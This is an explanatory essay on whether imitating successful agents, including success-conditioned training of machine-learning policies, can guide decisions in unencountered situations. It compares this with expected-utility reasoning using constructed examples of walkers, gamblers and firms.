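# Whether predictions about successful agents can guide action in situations they never encounter

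## Acting on a prediction about successful agents

One way to choose an action is to predict what a successful agent would do in the same position and do that. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. People use this method in moral advice, management and machine learning. It is an alternative to the standard method of decision theory (the study of rational choice), in which the agent compares the likely consequences of each option. Predictions about successful agents are easiest to make for situations those agents have often faced and hardest for situations they never encounter. Agents succeed by avoiding some of these unencountered situations.

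The idea is at least as old as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who in *The Handbook* (Perseids edition) advises anyone about to meet a person of high standing to consider "what Socrates or Zeno would have done in such circumstances". A junior manager who studies the careers of chief executives is doing something similar. So is an engineer who has a program attempt a task many times, then trains it to imitate the attempts that worked. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, sums up this family of training methods as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeeded". One common version fine-tunes a language model on its own correct answers.

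Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisational behaviour whose work Krakovsky (2004) describes, is a well-known critic of the managerial version. He jokes to his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. He noticed a more serious example at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics, and it struck Denrell that a founder needs the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, so someone who studies only the successes will associate risk with success. The failures disappear from view because failing firms close or change course. Denrell's paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* traces various false beliefs about good management to this missing evidence.

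Denrell's executives and founders at least faced the situations that their imitators want to know about. The case is harder when the successful agents never faced the situation.

### Policies, success and two kinds of calculation

A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation, including situations that never arise. (Writers on active inference, a theory of perception and action, often use the word for a planned sequence of actions instead.) Game theorists call this a strategy, and Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives an example. Player 1 chooses between C and D. Choosing D ends the game. After C, player 2 may end the game or hand the move back to player 1, who then chooses between G and H. If player 1 plans to start with D, she will never face the choice between G and H, but her strategy must still specify one. Osborne grants that "strategy" is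 an odd word for this, and suggests that readers, for the time being, treat the choice of G or H as a plan for mistakes. Player 1 intends to choose D, but if she chooses C by mistake, she will then choose G. Points are *off the path of play* if the players don't reach them when everyone follows their strategy. A policy can also involve chance, giving a probability for each action instead of specifying one action.

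*Success* means reaching a stated outcome, and it is normally yes or no. If the goal is to arrive by dark, a walker who arrives ten minutes late has failed, and so has one who breaks a leg. Treating such different failures as equal can make the pursuit of success unwise. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that even maximising the probability of a goal may not be sensible, and gives the example of an agent that minimises its chance of injury in a car accident by never getting into a car.

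The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability of A on the assumption that B holds. The familiar formula, which Alan Hájek discusses in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

If it rained on 200 days and the wind blew on 150 of those, the share of rainy days that were windy is 150/200, or 75%. If it never rained, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. Hájek regards this as a defect of the ratio formula, since a conditional probability may be well defined even when the condition has probability zero. Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, concludes that probabilities on such conditions are mostly more trouble than they are worth. The dispute matters little to someone working from a record of cases, because even if Hájek is right and the missing probability exists, they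 will have to get it from another source.

*Expected utility* is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities if the option is taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order.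 Classifying outcomes only as successes or failures leaves out the size of these differences and most of the order.

### The walkers on the pass

The following example is constructed, and so are all its numbers. A thousand walkers set out for a village, and success means arriving by dark. Of these, 900 take a valley road and 855 of them arrive. The other 100 take a mountain pass, where they meet a storm. Sixty press on and forty turn back, with these results:

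| Choice in the storm | Walkers | Arrive by dark | Reach a hut | Get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 60 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Turn back | 40 | 0 | 38 | 2 |

All 6 who arrive over the pass are local guides.

Suppose a visitor is on the pass, the storm has begun, and she decides to do whatever successful walkers do. In 855 of the 861 recorded successes, the walker was in the valley and never saw the storm. Only the other 6, or 0.7%, bear on her problem. All 6 walkers pressed on, so if she copies them, she will too.

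She may reasonably object that she isn't a guide. But if she excludes the guides, no walker is left who met the storm and arrived by dark, so the share of successful walkers on the pass who turned back is 0 out of 0, which is undefined.

She needs the records of the 94 walkers on the pass who failed. Half of all the walkers who pressed on got hurt, compared with one in twenty of those who turned back. More records of successful walkers would not help her, because turning back leads to the hut at best and reaching the hut does not count as success, so those records would never include anyone who turned back.

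### Avoided situations and novel ones

An *unencountered situation* is one that does not occur in the record of successful agents. If we set the guides aside, the storm is an unencountered situation that other people have met and successful agents stay out of. Staying out is also a large part of how they succeed, since 95% of travelers on the valley road arrive, compared with 6% on the pass. The storm is therefore an *avoided situation*.

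Now suppose that a flood carried off the bridge on the valley road last night. No walker in the record, successful or not, has faced this, so it is a *novel situation*. A walker who wants to know about the storm can look up the failures, if somebody recorded them, but for the bridge she has to reason from what she knows of rivers, or from cases that seem similar enough. The line between the two kinds of situation depends somewhat on how we describe them. Nobody has met this missing bridge, but plenty of people have met a flooded crossing, and whether their experience applies here is a matter of judgement.

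Mathematical work on imitating success usually excludes the problem by assumption. Russo assumes that the agent has some chance of success, however small, from every situation in which it still has a choice to make, so that no formula divides by zero. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, make a similar assumption. Where it fails, they delete the situations from which the initial policy never earns any reward and treat entering one of them as the end of the process. They note that this prevents the policy from improving in those situations. In the example of the storm without the guides, this procedure would treat the visitor's walk as over when the storm begins, even though she still has to decide whether to turn back.

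### Three readings of the question

"What would a successful agent do here?" can mean at least three things. In familiar situations the answers may well agree, and it is easy to switch from one meaning to another without noticing, but they differ in the storm.

The question can be read as asking for **a frequency in the record**, meaning how often successful agents took each action when they were in the situation. Russo defines the probability of an action as its frequency among the attempts that passed through the situation and ended in success. Calculating this takes only counts, not insight into anyone's character. In the storm example, the frequency of pressing on is 6/6, or 0/0 without the guides, which is undefined. Russo cautions that selecting successful attempts selects for luck as well as good actions, and that an imitator can repeat only the actions. If the storm happened to ease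 for the 6 guides, the visitor cannot copy that.

Epictetus plainly has in mind a counterfactual about a successful person. His reader is to imagine Socrates at a Roman dinner party and ask how he would behave, which requires no record of Socrates attending one. This question can have an answer even where the counts give 0/0, because people have *dispositions*: there is something a person would do in a situation, even if she never encounters it. The difficulty is finding out what she would do. A woman who took the valley road may have done so out of caution, in which case she would probably turn back in a storm. Or she may know nothing of mountains and would panic. Her arrival in the village is consistent with both explanations. The choice of person also matters, because a guide in the storm would know the path, and the visitor cannot gain that knowledge by imagining the guide.

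If a policy covers every situation, then each valley walker's policy has a clause for the storm on the pass, and the visitor might try to follow it. The walker might not actually do what the clause says, since a person whose rule is to turn back may freeze in the storm. A more serious problem is that the walker's success doesn't support the clause. Suppose two walkers both take the valley road and arrive, but one's policy is to turn back in a storm on the pass and the other's is to press on. Osborne notes that the outcome of a game depends only on the parts of the players' strategies that come into use. Similarly, both walkers succeed without using their storm clauses, so their success is not evidence for either one.

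The storm clause in a valley walker's policy may not even be part of the walker's own plan. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, offer an interpretation in which the unused parts of a player's strategy are the *other* players' beliefs about what she would do if she departed from her plan. They add that speaking of choosing a strategy then becomes problematic, since people do not usually choose beliefs. On this interpretation, a visitor who follows the storm clause is following other people's expectations of the walker. The clause would deserve more trust if she had thought about storms when she adopted it, but her safe arrival is no evidence that she did.

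### The rival view

The main alternative is for the visitor to evaluate her options directly, without considering successful agents. She should list her options, estimate how likely each outcome is under each one, weigh the outcomes by their value, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 companion entry on rivals to expected utility describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing means to one's ends.

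To apply the method to the storm, suppose arriving by dark is worth 10, a night in the hut 8 and getting hurt 0. Taking the proportions in the table at face value, pressing on has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2, and turning back has 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. With injury at 0 and arrival at 10, turning back has the higher expected utility as long as the hut is worth more than about 1.8. The calculation uses all 100 walkers who met the storm, including those who failed, and it values a night in the hut differently from a broken leg. If the visitor cared only about arriving by dark, and a night in the hut were as bad to her as an injury, she should press on, because that gives her a 10% chance of arriving and turning back gives her none. In that special case, comparing consequences and following the example of the successful walkers lead to the same choice.

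Even the 10% is doubtful for her, because it comes entirely from guides and pressing on will not turn a visitor into a guide. She can correct for this by counting only walkers like herself, none of whom arrived over the pass. Decision theorists also disagree about what "the probability of an outcome if the option is taken" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts evidential decision theory, which uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act, with causal decision theory, which considers what the act would lead to while holding fixed the probabilities of whatever lies outside the agent's control. The two give the same answer when the act carries no information about those outside facts and certain other conditions hold. Infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk also pose challenges for decision theory.

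A defender of the rival view can still use what successful people do as evidence. If the visitor sees a guide turn back, she has learned something about the storm and should change her estimates accordingly. The disagreement is over whether a prediction about successful agents can replace the comparison of consequences. Replacing it would save a good deal of work because, as Russo observes, imitating success improves a policy without requiring an estimate of how good each option is. Comparing consequences requires those estimates, sometimes with little evidence. The walker at the missing bridge has no counts of any kind, so she must judge for herself how deep the water is and how likely it is to sweep her away.

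## The view that it is enough to condition on success

A planner can work backwards from her goal instead of comparing the consequences of her options. She assumes that she has succeeded, infers what she most probably did to get there, and does it. Researchers call this *planning by inference*. Imperial College London explains the idea in the same way in a description of its research on agency, and traces it to robotics.

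This view is attractive because it lets a planner use the same methods as a doctor who infers a disease from its symptoms. Success takes the place of the symptoms as the evidence, and the planner's own action takes the place of the disease as the hidden cause. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) describes a delivery problem with two boxes, three trucks and four cities, where some box must be in Paris after ten steps. The planner fixes the starting position and the final condition, and an ordinary inference algorithm infers the actions in between. The idea also serves as a model of human thinking. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* applies it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. Each candidate policy gets a probability proportional to its prior probability (how likely it was before the planner considered the goal)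 multiplied by its chance of leading to the next subgoal.

### Old probability times success rate

Suppose a record shows what agents did in some situation and how each attempt ended. The policy that produced the record is the *behaviour policy*. Write π(a) for the probability that it takes action a in that situation, q(a) for the share of those attempts that succeed, and v for the success rate over all actions together. The probability that an attempt involves a and also succeeds is π(a) × q(a). Dividing by the probability of success gives the probability of a among the successes:

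new π(a) = π(a) × q(a) / v

*Success conditioning* means choosing actions with new probabilities based on how often they succeed. An action's new probability is its old probability times its success rate, divided by the average success rate. Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely, and those that succeed less often become less likely.

Conditioning on success works well for the thousand walkers at the fork between the valley road and the mountain pass. The behaviour policy takes the valley with probability 90%, walkers who take it arrive 95% of the time, and the average success rate is 86.1%. Conditioning therefore raises the probability of taking the valley to 0.9 × 0.95 / 0.861, or 99.3%. Walkers who choose with the new probabilities arrive 94.4% of the time.

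### Why the success rate cannot fall

Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. For a single choice, the new success rate is the sum of π(a) × q(a)² / v over the actions. Dividing this by the old rate, v, gives the average of the squared success rates divided by the square of their average. The average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this ratio is never below 1. It exceeds 1 by the variance of the success rates divided by v². Russo calls this quantity *action-influence*, because it measures how much the outcome depends on which action the behaviour policy picks.

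In a task with several steps, q(a) is the chance of success if the agent takes a now and follows the behaviour policy afterwards. Conditioning on success improves the current choice as if the later steps would still follow that policy. It also improves the later steps, which cannot lower the chance of success, so the relative rise in the success rate from any situation is at least as large as the action-influence there.

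Russo also shows that three quantities are exactly equal in every situation: the relative improvement from changing the present step alone, the action-influence, and the size of the change in the policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures that last quantity by squaring the change in each action's probability, dividing by the old probability, and adding up the results. An engineer can calculate it from the old and new policies without running any new trials, and if it is small, she knows that the policy has hardly improved.

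Russo's main theorem shows that success conditioning exactly solves the problem of finding the best new policy in a *trust region*, which contains the policies within a limited distance of the old one. Many methods in machine learning search within such a region. They need the limit because they estimate the gain from the situations that the old policy ran into, and a very different policy would run into different ones. Success conditioning maximises the estimated gain, subject to the condition that the χ² change, added up over situations, is no greater than the total action-influence. Both totals weight each situation by how often it occurs in successful attempts. The record determines the size of the region, which the user usually has to choose in other methods.

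The χ² measure discourages the method from making rare actions much more likely. Raising an action's probability by five percentage points adds 0.005 to the total if the action started at 50%, and 0.25 if it started at 1%. Russo compares χ² with the more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a fixed limit on the total change, an action with initial probability δ can rise to a probability of the order of √δ under χ² and 1/log(1/δ) under Kullback–Leibler. Leaving constants aside, a one-in-a-million action could rise to about 0.1% under the first limit and 7% under the second.

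Together these results make a strong case for conditioning on success. The method needs only a record and a test of success. It cannot lower the success rate, and the user can see from the policy itself when the method has achieved little.

### A very small step

The improvement may be tiny, however. Russo gives the example of two slot machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. After conditioning on success, the policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. The gain is 0.00005, which is 1% of the gain from always pulling the better arm. Action-influence, relative improvement and policy change all equal 0.0001.

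The player can condition again, treating the new policy as the behaviour policy. Each round multiplies the odds on the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Starting from even odds, she needs about 230 rounds to put 99% of the probability on that arm. Brun and Sun prove that repeated conditioning eventually reaches the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes. For a single choice, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, but it also grows as the second-best action's success rate approaches the best action's. For tasks with many steps, their upper bound on the number of rounds can be far larger. They point out that anyone who knows the success rates in a single choice can pick the best action at once.

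A defender can reply that the success rates are often uncertain. If two arms differ by one percentage point, the worse one would look better nearly half the time after 100 pulls of each, and it takes about 20,000 pulls of each before the gap is twice its standard error. A player who switches entirely to the arm that looks better relies heavily on the record. Success conditioning shifts choices only slightly toward that arm, which is sensible when the record is short, but the shift is just as small when the record is long enough to show which arm is better.

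### The rent and the lottery numbers

The player in the slot machine example loses little by being slow, but the stakes are much higher in an example from online discussion of planning by inference. A tenant has $25 and needs $200 for the rent. She can gamble the $25 for a 1/16 chance of getting the $200. She also knows tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, and entering them would certainly pay the rent. But before she considers her goal, the probability that she enters those numbers is one in a million.

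Suppose that the prior probability of the gamble is 1/2 and that everything else she might do leaves the rent unpaid. Conditioning on success multiplies the gamble's probability by 1/16 and that of the numbers by 1, then rescales both. The odds develop as follows:

| Rounds of conditioning | Odds of the gamble against the numbers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 31,250 to 1 |
| 2 | 1,953 to 1 |
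| 3 | 122 to 1 |
| 4 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 2.1 |
| 6 | 1 to 34 |

After one round she almost certainly gambles. Her chance of paying the rent has doubled, from 3.1% to 6.3%, so Russo's guarantee holds, but she almost never uses the method that is certain to work. It takes five rounds before she is more likely to use the right numbers than to gamble, and that assumes she calculates exactly. If she imagines plans at random and keeps the ones that pay the rent, she will have to imagine about a million before she can expect one with the right numbers. If none turns up, she will give the right numbers a probability of zero.

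The result also depends on what counts as one action. The prior on entering the winning numbers is so low because filling in a ticket involves several separate choices, each with many options. If entering them were a single option with a prior probability of 1/4, it would be favoured over the gamble by 8 to 1 after one round. A tenant who compares consequences would prefer certainty to a 1/16 chance however she described the actions. I think this dependence on description is a more serious defect than slowness, because the idea of success doesn't settle how to divide behaviour into actions.

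### A winning self worth copying

A program can avoid the long series of rounds if it predicts its own choices accurately. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant describes such a program in the talk *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms*. It relies on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical statements. A program's output is a matter of logic, so the program can assign a probability to its own next move. In Garrabrant's test game, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The program predicts its own move on the assumption that it wins, then makes the predicted move.

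Let p be the probability that the program gives to going left. Conditional on winning, this becomes p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p). If p is 1/2, the program will go left with probability 2/3, so its prediction was wrong. An accurate prediction has to satisfy p = 2p/(1 + p), and only 0 and 1 do. Garrabrant excludes 0 by adding a rule that if the program gives either direction a probability below some small number ε, it goes in that direction. The program then settles on going left with probability 1 − ε.

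A program that picks the direction with the better chance of winning, under the same extra rule, ends up behaving the same way. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, that program maximises expected utility, apart from its occasional experiments. So copying one's winning self and maximising expected utility lead to the same behaviour at this *fixed point*, where prediction and behaviour agree. The gap between the two slot machine arms no longer matters either, because requiring accurate self-prediction has the same effect as playing an unlimited number of rounds.

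This is the best argument that conditioning on success is enough, but it gives up what made the method attractive, which was not needing accurate beliefs about how each option would turn out. The program needs those beliefs, just as a comparison of consequences does, and it gets them by trying each option with probability ε. When a questioner complained about the extra rule, Garrabrant agreed that it was "pretty awful". The program also does badly in some puzzles where someone else predicts its choice.

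### Situations without successes and actions without precedent

Russo's guarantee holds only if success is possible from every situation, and without the guides a walker in the storm cannot succeed. The method still helps a walker at the start, who will now certainly take the valley. But neither the method nor Brun and Sun's remedy of deleting situations with no chance of success helps a visitor who is already in the storm. She could go on choosing as earlier walkers did there, but none of those choices led to success. She could also sensibly adopt a goal that some walkers in the storm have reached, such as getting to the hut. She would have to choose that goal by her own values, because conditioning on success does not determine which goal to adopt.

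Difficult situations become rare among successful attempts well before their success rate reaches zero. By Russo's formula, a situation's frequency among successful attempts equals its frequency among all attempts, multiplied by the success rate from that situation and divided by the overall success rate. This is why the storm, which one walker in ten met, accounts for so few of the recorded successes. Someone who studies only the successes therefore sees the fewest examples of the situations in which she is most likely to fail.

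Actions can be missing as well. If the behaviour policy never takes an action, that action's probability is zero, and multiplying it by a success rate leaves it at zero in every later round. If no walker had ever tried a good shelter fifty metres off the path, conditioning on success would never send anyone there. Brun and Sun count this restriction as a source of stability, which it is when untried actions may be disastrous. Russo warns that progress could stall because nothing forces the agent to explore. At the missing bridge, every action is untried in the relevant sense, so the rule has no successes to condition on.

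### Luck that an imitator cannot repeat

Luck in successful attempts doesn't lower an imitator's success rate if she follows the exact rule, which weights each action by how often it works, but it misleads her if she also bases her beliefs about the world only on the successes. None of the 6 walkers who arrived over the pass got hurt, although half of all those who pressed on did. A visitor who assumes success when she predicts the effects of pressing on will therefore predict no risk of injury.

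Luck can also mislead a planner who looks for the single most likely story that ends in success. Suppose two plans are equally probable beforehand. Plan A succeeds in just one way, with a probability of 30%. Plan B succeeds in ten different ways, each with a probability of 8%, for a total of 80%. The most likely successful story involves A, although B is far more likely to succeed. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and show that the usual ones are adequate only where chance plays a small part. They argue that planning is a distinct type of inference with its own formula.

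*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained a model to predict the next action in recorded attempts from the situation and the *return*, meaning the total reward still to come. To get good behaviour, the user asks the model for the actions that go with a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this can fail even with unlimited data, because some returns are due to luck. In their example, the record contains a safe action and two gambles, all equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. In two-thirds of the attempts that earned exactly 1, the action was the safe one, and in the other third it was that gamble, so a model that copies these attempts loses 0.17 on average.

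Russo's guarantee still holds in this example, since by these figures the chance of earning exactly 1 rises from 1/2 to 5/6. But the user cared about the average return and conditioned on earning exactly 1. Paster and colleagues prove that an imitator can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on the goal does not change the probabilities of chance events. Their method groups attempts by what the agent did, so that luck averages out within each group, and then conditions on the group's average return. It earned 1.0 in the gambling task, where the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02.

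Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, found that a little randomness can make conditioning on success fail badly. In one version of an example from the paper, the good action works 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the record, while the bad action works 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. Both actions produce the same number of successes, so an agent that imitates successful attempts chooses each action half the time. The researchers also constructed a task with no randomness in which conditioning on a high return requires a record of around 10^(H/2) attempts to find the better first move, where H is the number of steps. For twenty steps, that is ten billion attempts. Methods that evaluate individual steps need only a record that contains the relevant steps.

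*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that relabel each attempt as a success at whatever it achieved. It found that imitating the relabelled attempts does not necessarily improve the policy, though a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. This is compatible with Russo's result, which concerns a single fixed criterion of success.

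### Success at what?

The guarantee covers only the criterion that the planner chose. On the pass, with the guides included, the old probability of pressing on is 60%, its success rate is 10%, and the average success rate is 6%. The new probability is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.06 = 1, so a visitor who conditions on arriving by dark is certain to press on. If everyone pressed on and the recorded rates held, arrivals would rise from 6% to 10% and injuries from 32% to 50%. The policy change would be 0.67, which equals the relative improvement in arrivals but would not measure the extra injuries.

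To include outcomes of different value, Russo has the planner scale the values to run from 0 to 1 and count each attempt as a success with a probability equal to its scaled value. With the earlier values of 10 for arriving, 8 for the hut and 0 for injury, all arrivals, 80% of nights in the hut and no injuries count as successes. The success rates are then 42% for pressing on and 76% for turning back. One round of conditioning lowers the probability of pressing on from 60% to 45%, and nine rounds raise the probability of turning back above 99%. When success is defined this way, maximising its probability is the same as maximising expected utility. But the visitor has to know how much she values a night in the hut, and she needs the records of the walkers who didn't arrive.

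In practice, people often set a threshold instead and count every result above it as a success. Russo tests this on a hundred slot machine arms. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, with many results close to 0 or 1, and the last pays 0.9 on average with little variation. At a threshold of 0.8, the good arm succeeds about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical volatile arm. At 0.99, the volatile arm succeeds more often, about 6% of the time compared with about 1.5% for the good arm. Russo finds that moderately high thresholds raise the average payment faster than his graded method does, but very high ones lower it because the imitator moves towards the arms with the most extreme results.

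## Copying the best performers when agents differ

Someone who copies the best performer she can find sets the highest possible threshold for success, since only the top result counts. That should worry her, but people often copy the successful, and with good reason. Copying usually takes less time and effort than trial and error, and an experienced person has already tried several things and given up the ones that failed.

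### A tournament of learning strategies

The best evidence for copying comes from a computer tournament with a prize of €10,000, which Rendell, Boyd and colleagues describe in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). Entrants submitted 104 strategies for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. Each behaviour had a random payoff, usually low and occasionally very high, and payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent made one of three moves:

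- *Innovate* taught the agent a random new behaviour and its exact payoff.
- *Observe* taught it a behaviour that another agent was using, with an inexact payoff and some chance of picking up the wrong behaviour.
- *Exploit* used a behaviour that the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

One agent in fifty died each round. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of each simulation.

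Most theories at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and innovating would do best. Innovate and Observe each took one round, so copying saved no time, yet strategies that did more of their learning by observing tended to score higher. The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing. When the organisers altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists.

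Copying won even though 53% of the Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Rendell and colleagues explain that agents usually exploited the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that other agents had already selected as their best. If payoffs follow the exponential distribution used in the tournament and average 1, the better of two random behaviours has an average payoff of 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3, compared with 1 for the single random behaviour an innovator learns. Copying did badly in simulations where copiers could not benefit from other agents' selection.

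The winner also trusted information less as it aged. If a behaviour paid w when the agent learned about it i rounds ago, the average behaviour pays m, and each payoff changes with probability p per round, the expected payoff now is:

w × (1 − p)^i + m × (1 − (1 − p)^i)

With w = 10, m = 2 and p = 0.1, the expected payoff is 6.7 after five rounds and 3.0 after twenty. An agent that uses this formula will abandon an old success sooner in a world that changes quickly.

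People may copy too little. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes an online quiz in which participants who copied more scored higher when they could see information about other people's success. Yet 68 of the 225 participants never copied, and only 19 copied on more than half of the questions. The link between copying and scores comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is only suggestive.

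The tournament is better evidence for copying in general than for copying the best. Agents could not identify one another, so they could not pick out the top earner. Each behaviour gave every agent the same payoff until that payoff changed, so nobody could look successful because of one lucky round or have a special talent for one behaviour. The copiers also relied on others to innovate. The strategies that did best tended to produce lower average earnings when everyone in a population used them. Without copying errors, which sometimes introduced new behaviours, a population made up only of copiers could not keep its earnings high.

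### Lucky winners

Suppose a safe option always pays 6, while a risky option pays 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The risky option pays 2 on average. If 20 people use it, the probability that at least one wins is 1 − 0.8^20, or 98.8%. When someone wins, the top earner is a risky user, and a safe user who copies her gives up a guaranteed 6 for an average of 2. Even with four risky users, the top earner is more likely than not to be one of them.

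Competition has a similar effect on firms whose results vary continuously. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which the variability of a firm's results matters more, and their average less, as the number of competitors grows. Suppose results are normally distributed, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 for a hundred cautious firms, and mean 9 and standard deviation 3 for a hundred bold ones. A randomly chosen cautious firm does better than a randomly chosen bold one 62% of the time. But the best cautious firm's expected result is about 12.5 and the best bold firm's is about 16.5, so someone who copies the industry leader will nearly always copy a bold firm.

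If each round is independent, the copier can avoid most of this problem by waiting for a longer record. When she compares total earnings over ten rounds, the probability that any of the 20 risky users has earned more than the safe users falls to 1.7%.

One success often makes the next more likely. A hit song gets more airplay, and a firm that wins one large contract finds the next easier to win. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied how such reinforcement affects the link between performance and ability. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, they simulated five million players in a game of 50 rounds, each ending in success or failure. Players differed in skill and in how strongly the result of one round affected the next.

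A constructed example shows how the most successful players can be the less able ones. Ann succeeds in each round with probability 0.7, regardless of earlier results. Bob has a skill of 0.5, which is his chance of success in the first round. After that, his chance is a weighted average of the previous result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and his skill, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. He therefore succeeds with probability 0.95 after a success and 0.05 after a failure. Over 50 rounds, Ann averages 35 successes and Bob averages 25, but Bob has a 4% chance of a perfect score, while Ann's chance is less than one in fifty million. If half the players are like Ann and half like Bob, virtually everyone with a perfect score has Bob's lower skill. Copying a perfect scorer's way of playing would then give about ten fewer successes on average than copying Ann's.

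The effect depends on how much players differ in merit and in the strength of reinforcement. Liu and Tsay explain that the model assumes a narrower spread in merit. The best players to learn from are then the "second best", whose results are good but not extreme. They cite an analysis of 8,297 musical acts in the American Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45 on average, while acts that reached places 22 to 30 had the best predicted position. Chart positions are an imperfect measure of talent, since they also depend on marketing and fashion, but the next position is close to what a record company wants to know when deciding whom to sign.

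These findings don't justify a general preference for copying the second-best performers. Liu and Tsay accept that the most successful may be both luckier and more able than others, in which case copying them makes sense. In a survey about academic papers, they also found signs that success can be an unreliable guide in the middle of the range. Among moderately highly cited papers, particularly in management, more citations were sometimes associated with fewer votes for impact. A copier therefore needs to know something about how success arises in her field to tell which performers to discount.

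### Failures that have disappeared

Averaging many results works only if the record still includes the bad ones. Suppose 20 firms use the safe option, 20 use the risky one, and any firm that earns nothing closes. After one round, about four risky firms remain, each with earnings of 10, alongside 20 safe firms with earnings of 6. An observer who averages every firm she can see will conclude that the risky option is better by 4, when it is actually worse by 4 once the closed firms are counted.

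Denrell's criticism of business success stories rests on this effect, which books and the business press make worse by concentrating on the most successful survivors. He argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that risk can look profitable in such a record even when it makes no difference to the average result. A practice that pays 10 or nothing with equal probability has the same average payoff as one that always pays 5, but if firms close when they earn nothing, all the visible users of the risky practice will have earned 10.

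Selecting the firms that have lasted longest doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, presents a simple model in which the average skill of survivors can rise at first and eventually fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking. Long survival may also be weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Firms' failure rates tend to rise with age and then fall, which suggests that older firms have learned from their mistakes, but Liu and Tsay describe a model that produces the same pattern from chance alone. In this model, firms gain or lose resources at random and close if they run out, so those that were lucky early are further from closing.

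Recovering the lost records would help, but people would still have to interpret them fairly. Krakovsky reports Denrell's observation that people call the same behaviour visionary when it succeeds and reckless when it fails. An observer who labels firms this way will find that visionary firms always succeed.

### Beating a rival and losing money

Copying can also go wrong when luck plays no part, the record is complete and the agents are identical. Two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm produces 30 units, the price is 40 and each makes a profit of 30 × 30 = 900. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output.

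Now one firm raises its output to 35. The price falls to 35, so that firm earns 25 × 35 = 875 and its rival earns 25 × 30 = 750. The larger firm has lowered its own profit, but it has lowered its rival's more and is now the better performer. If the rival copies it, both earn 700. The same thing can happen again:

| One firm moves | Its profit | Its rival's profit | Profit of each after the rival copies |
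|---|---|---|---|
| from 30 to 35 | 875 | 750 | 700 |
| from 35 to 40 | 600 | 525 | 400 |
| from 40 to 45 | 225 | 200 | 0 |

When each firm produces 45, the price equals the cost and neither makes a profit. Copying the better performer keeps both firms at 45. If one firm cuts its output to 40, its profit rises from 0 to 200, but its rival, still producing 45, earns 225, so the first firm copies the rival and returns to 45.

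The record accurately shows that the larger firm earned more, but not what happens when both firms produce 35, because that situation arises only once the rival copies. If the rival compared the consequences of its options, it would not copy, since it earns 750 by staying at 30 and 700 by copying. Its best reply is to reduce its output to 27.5, which earns about 756.

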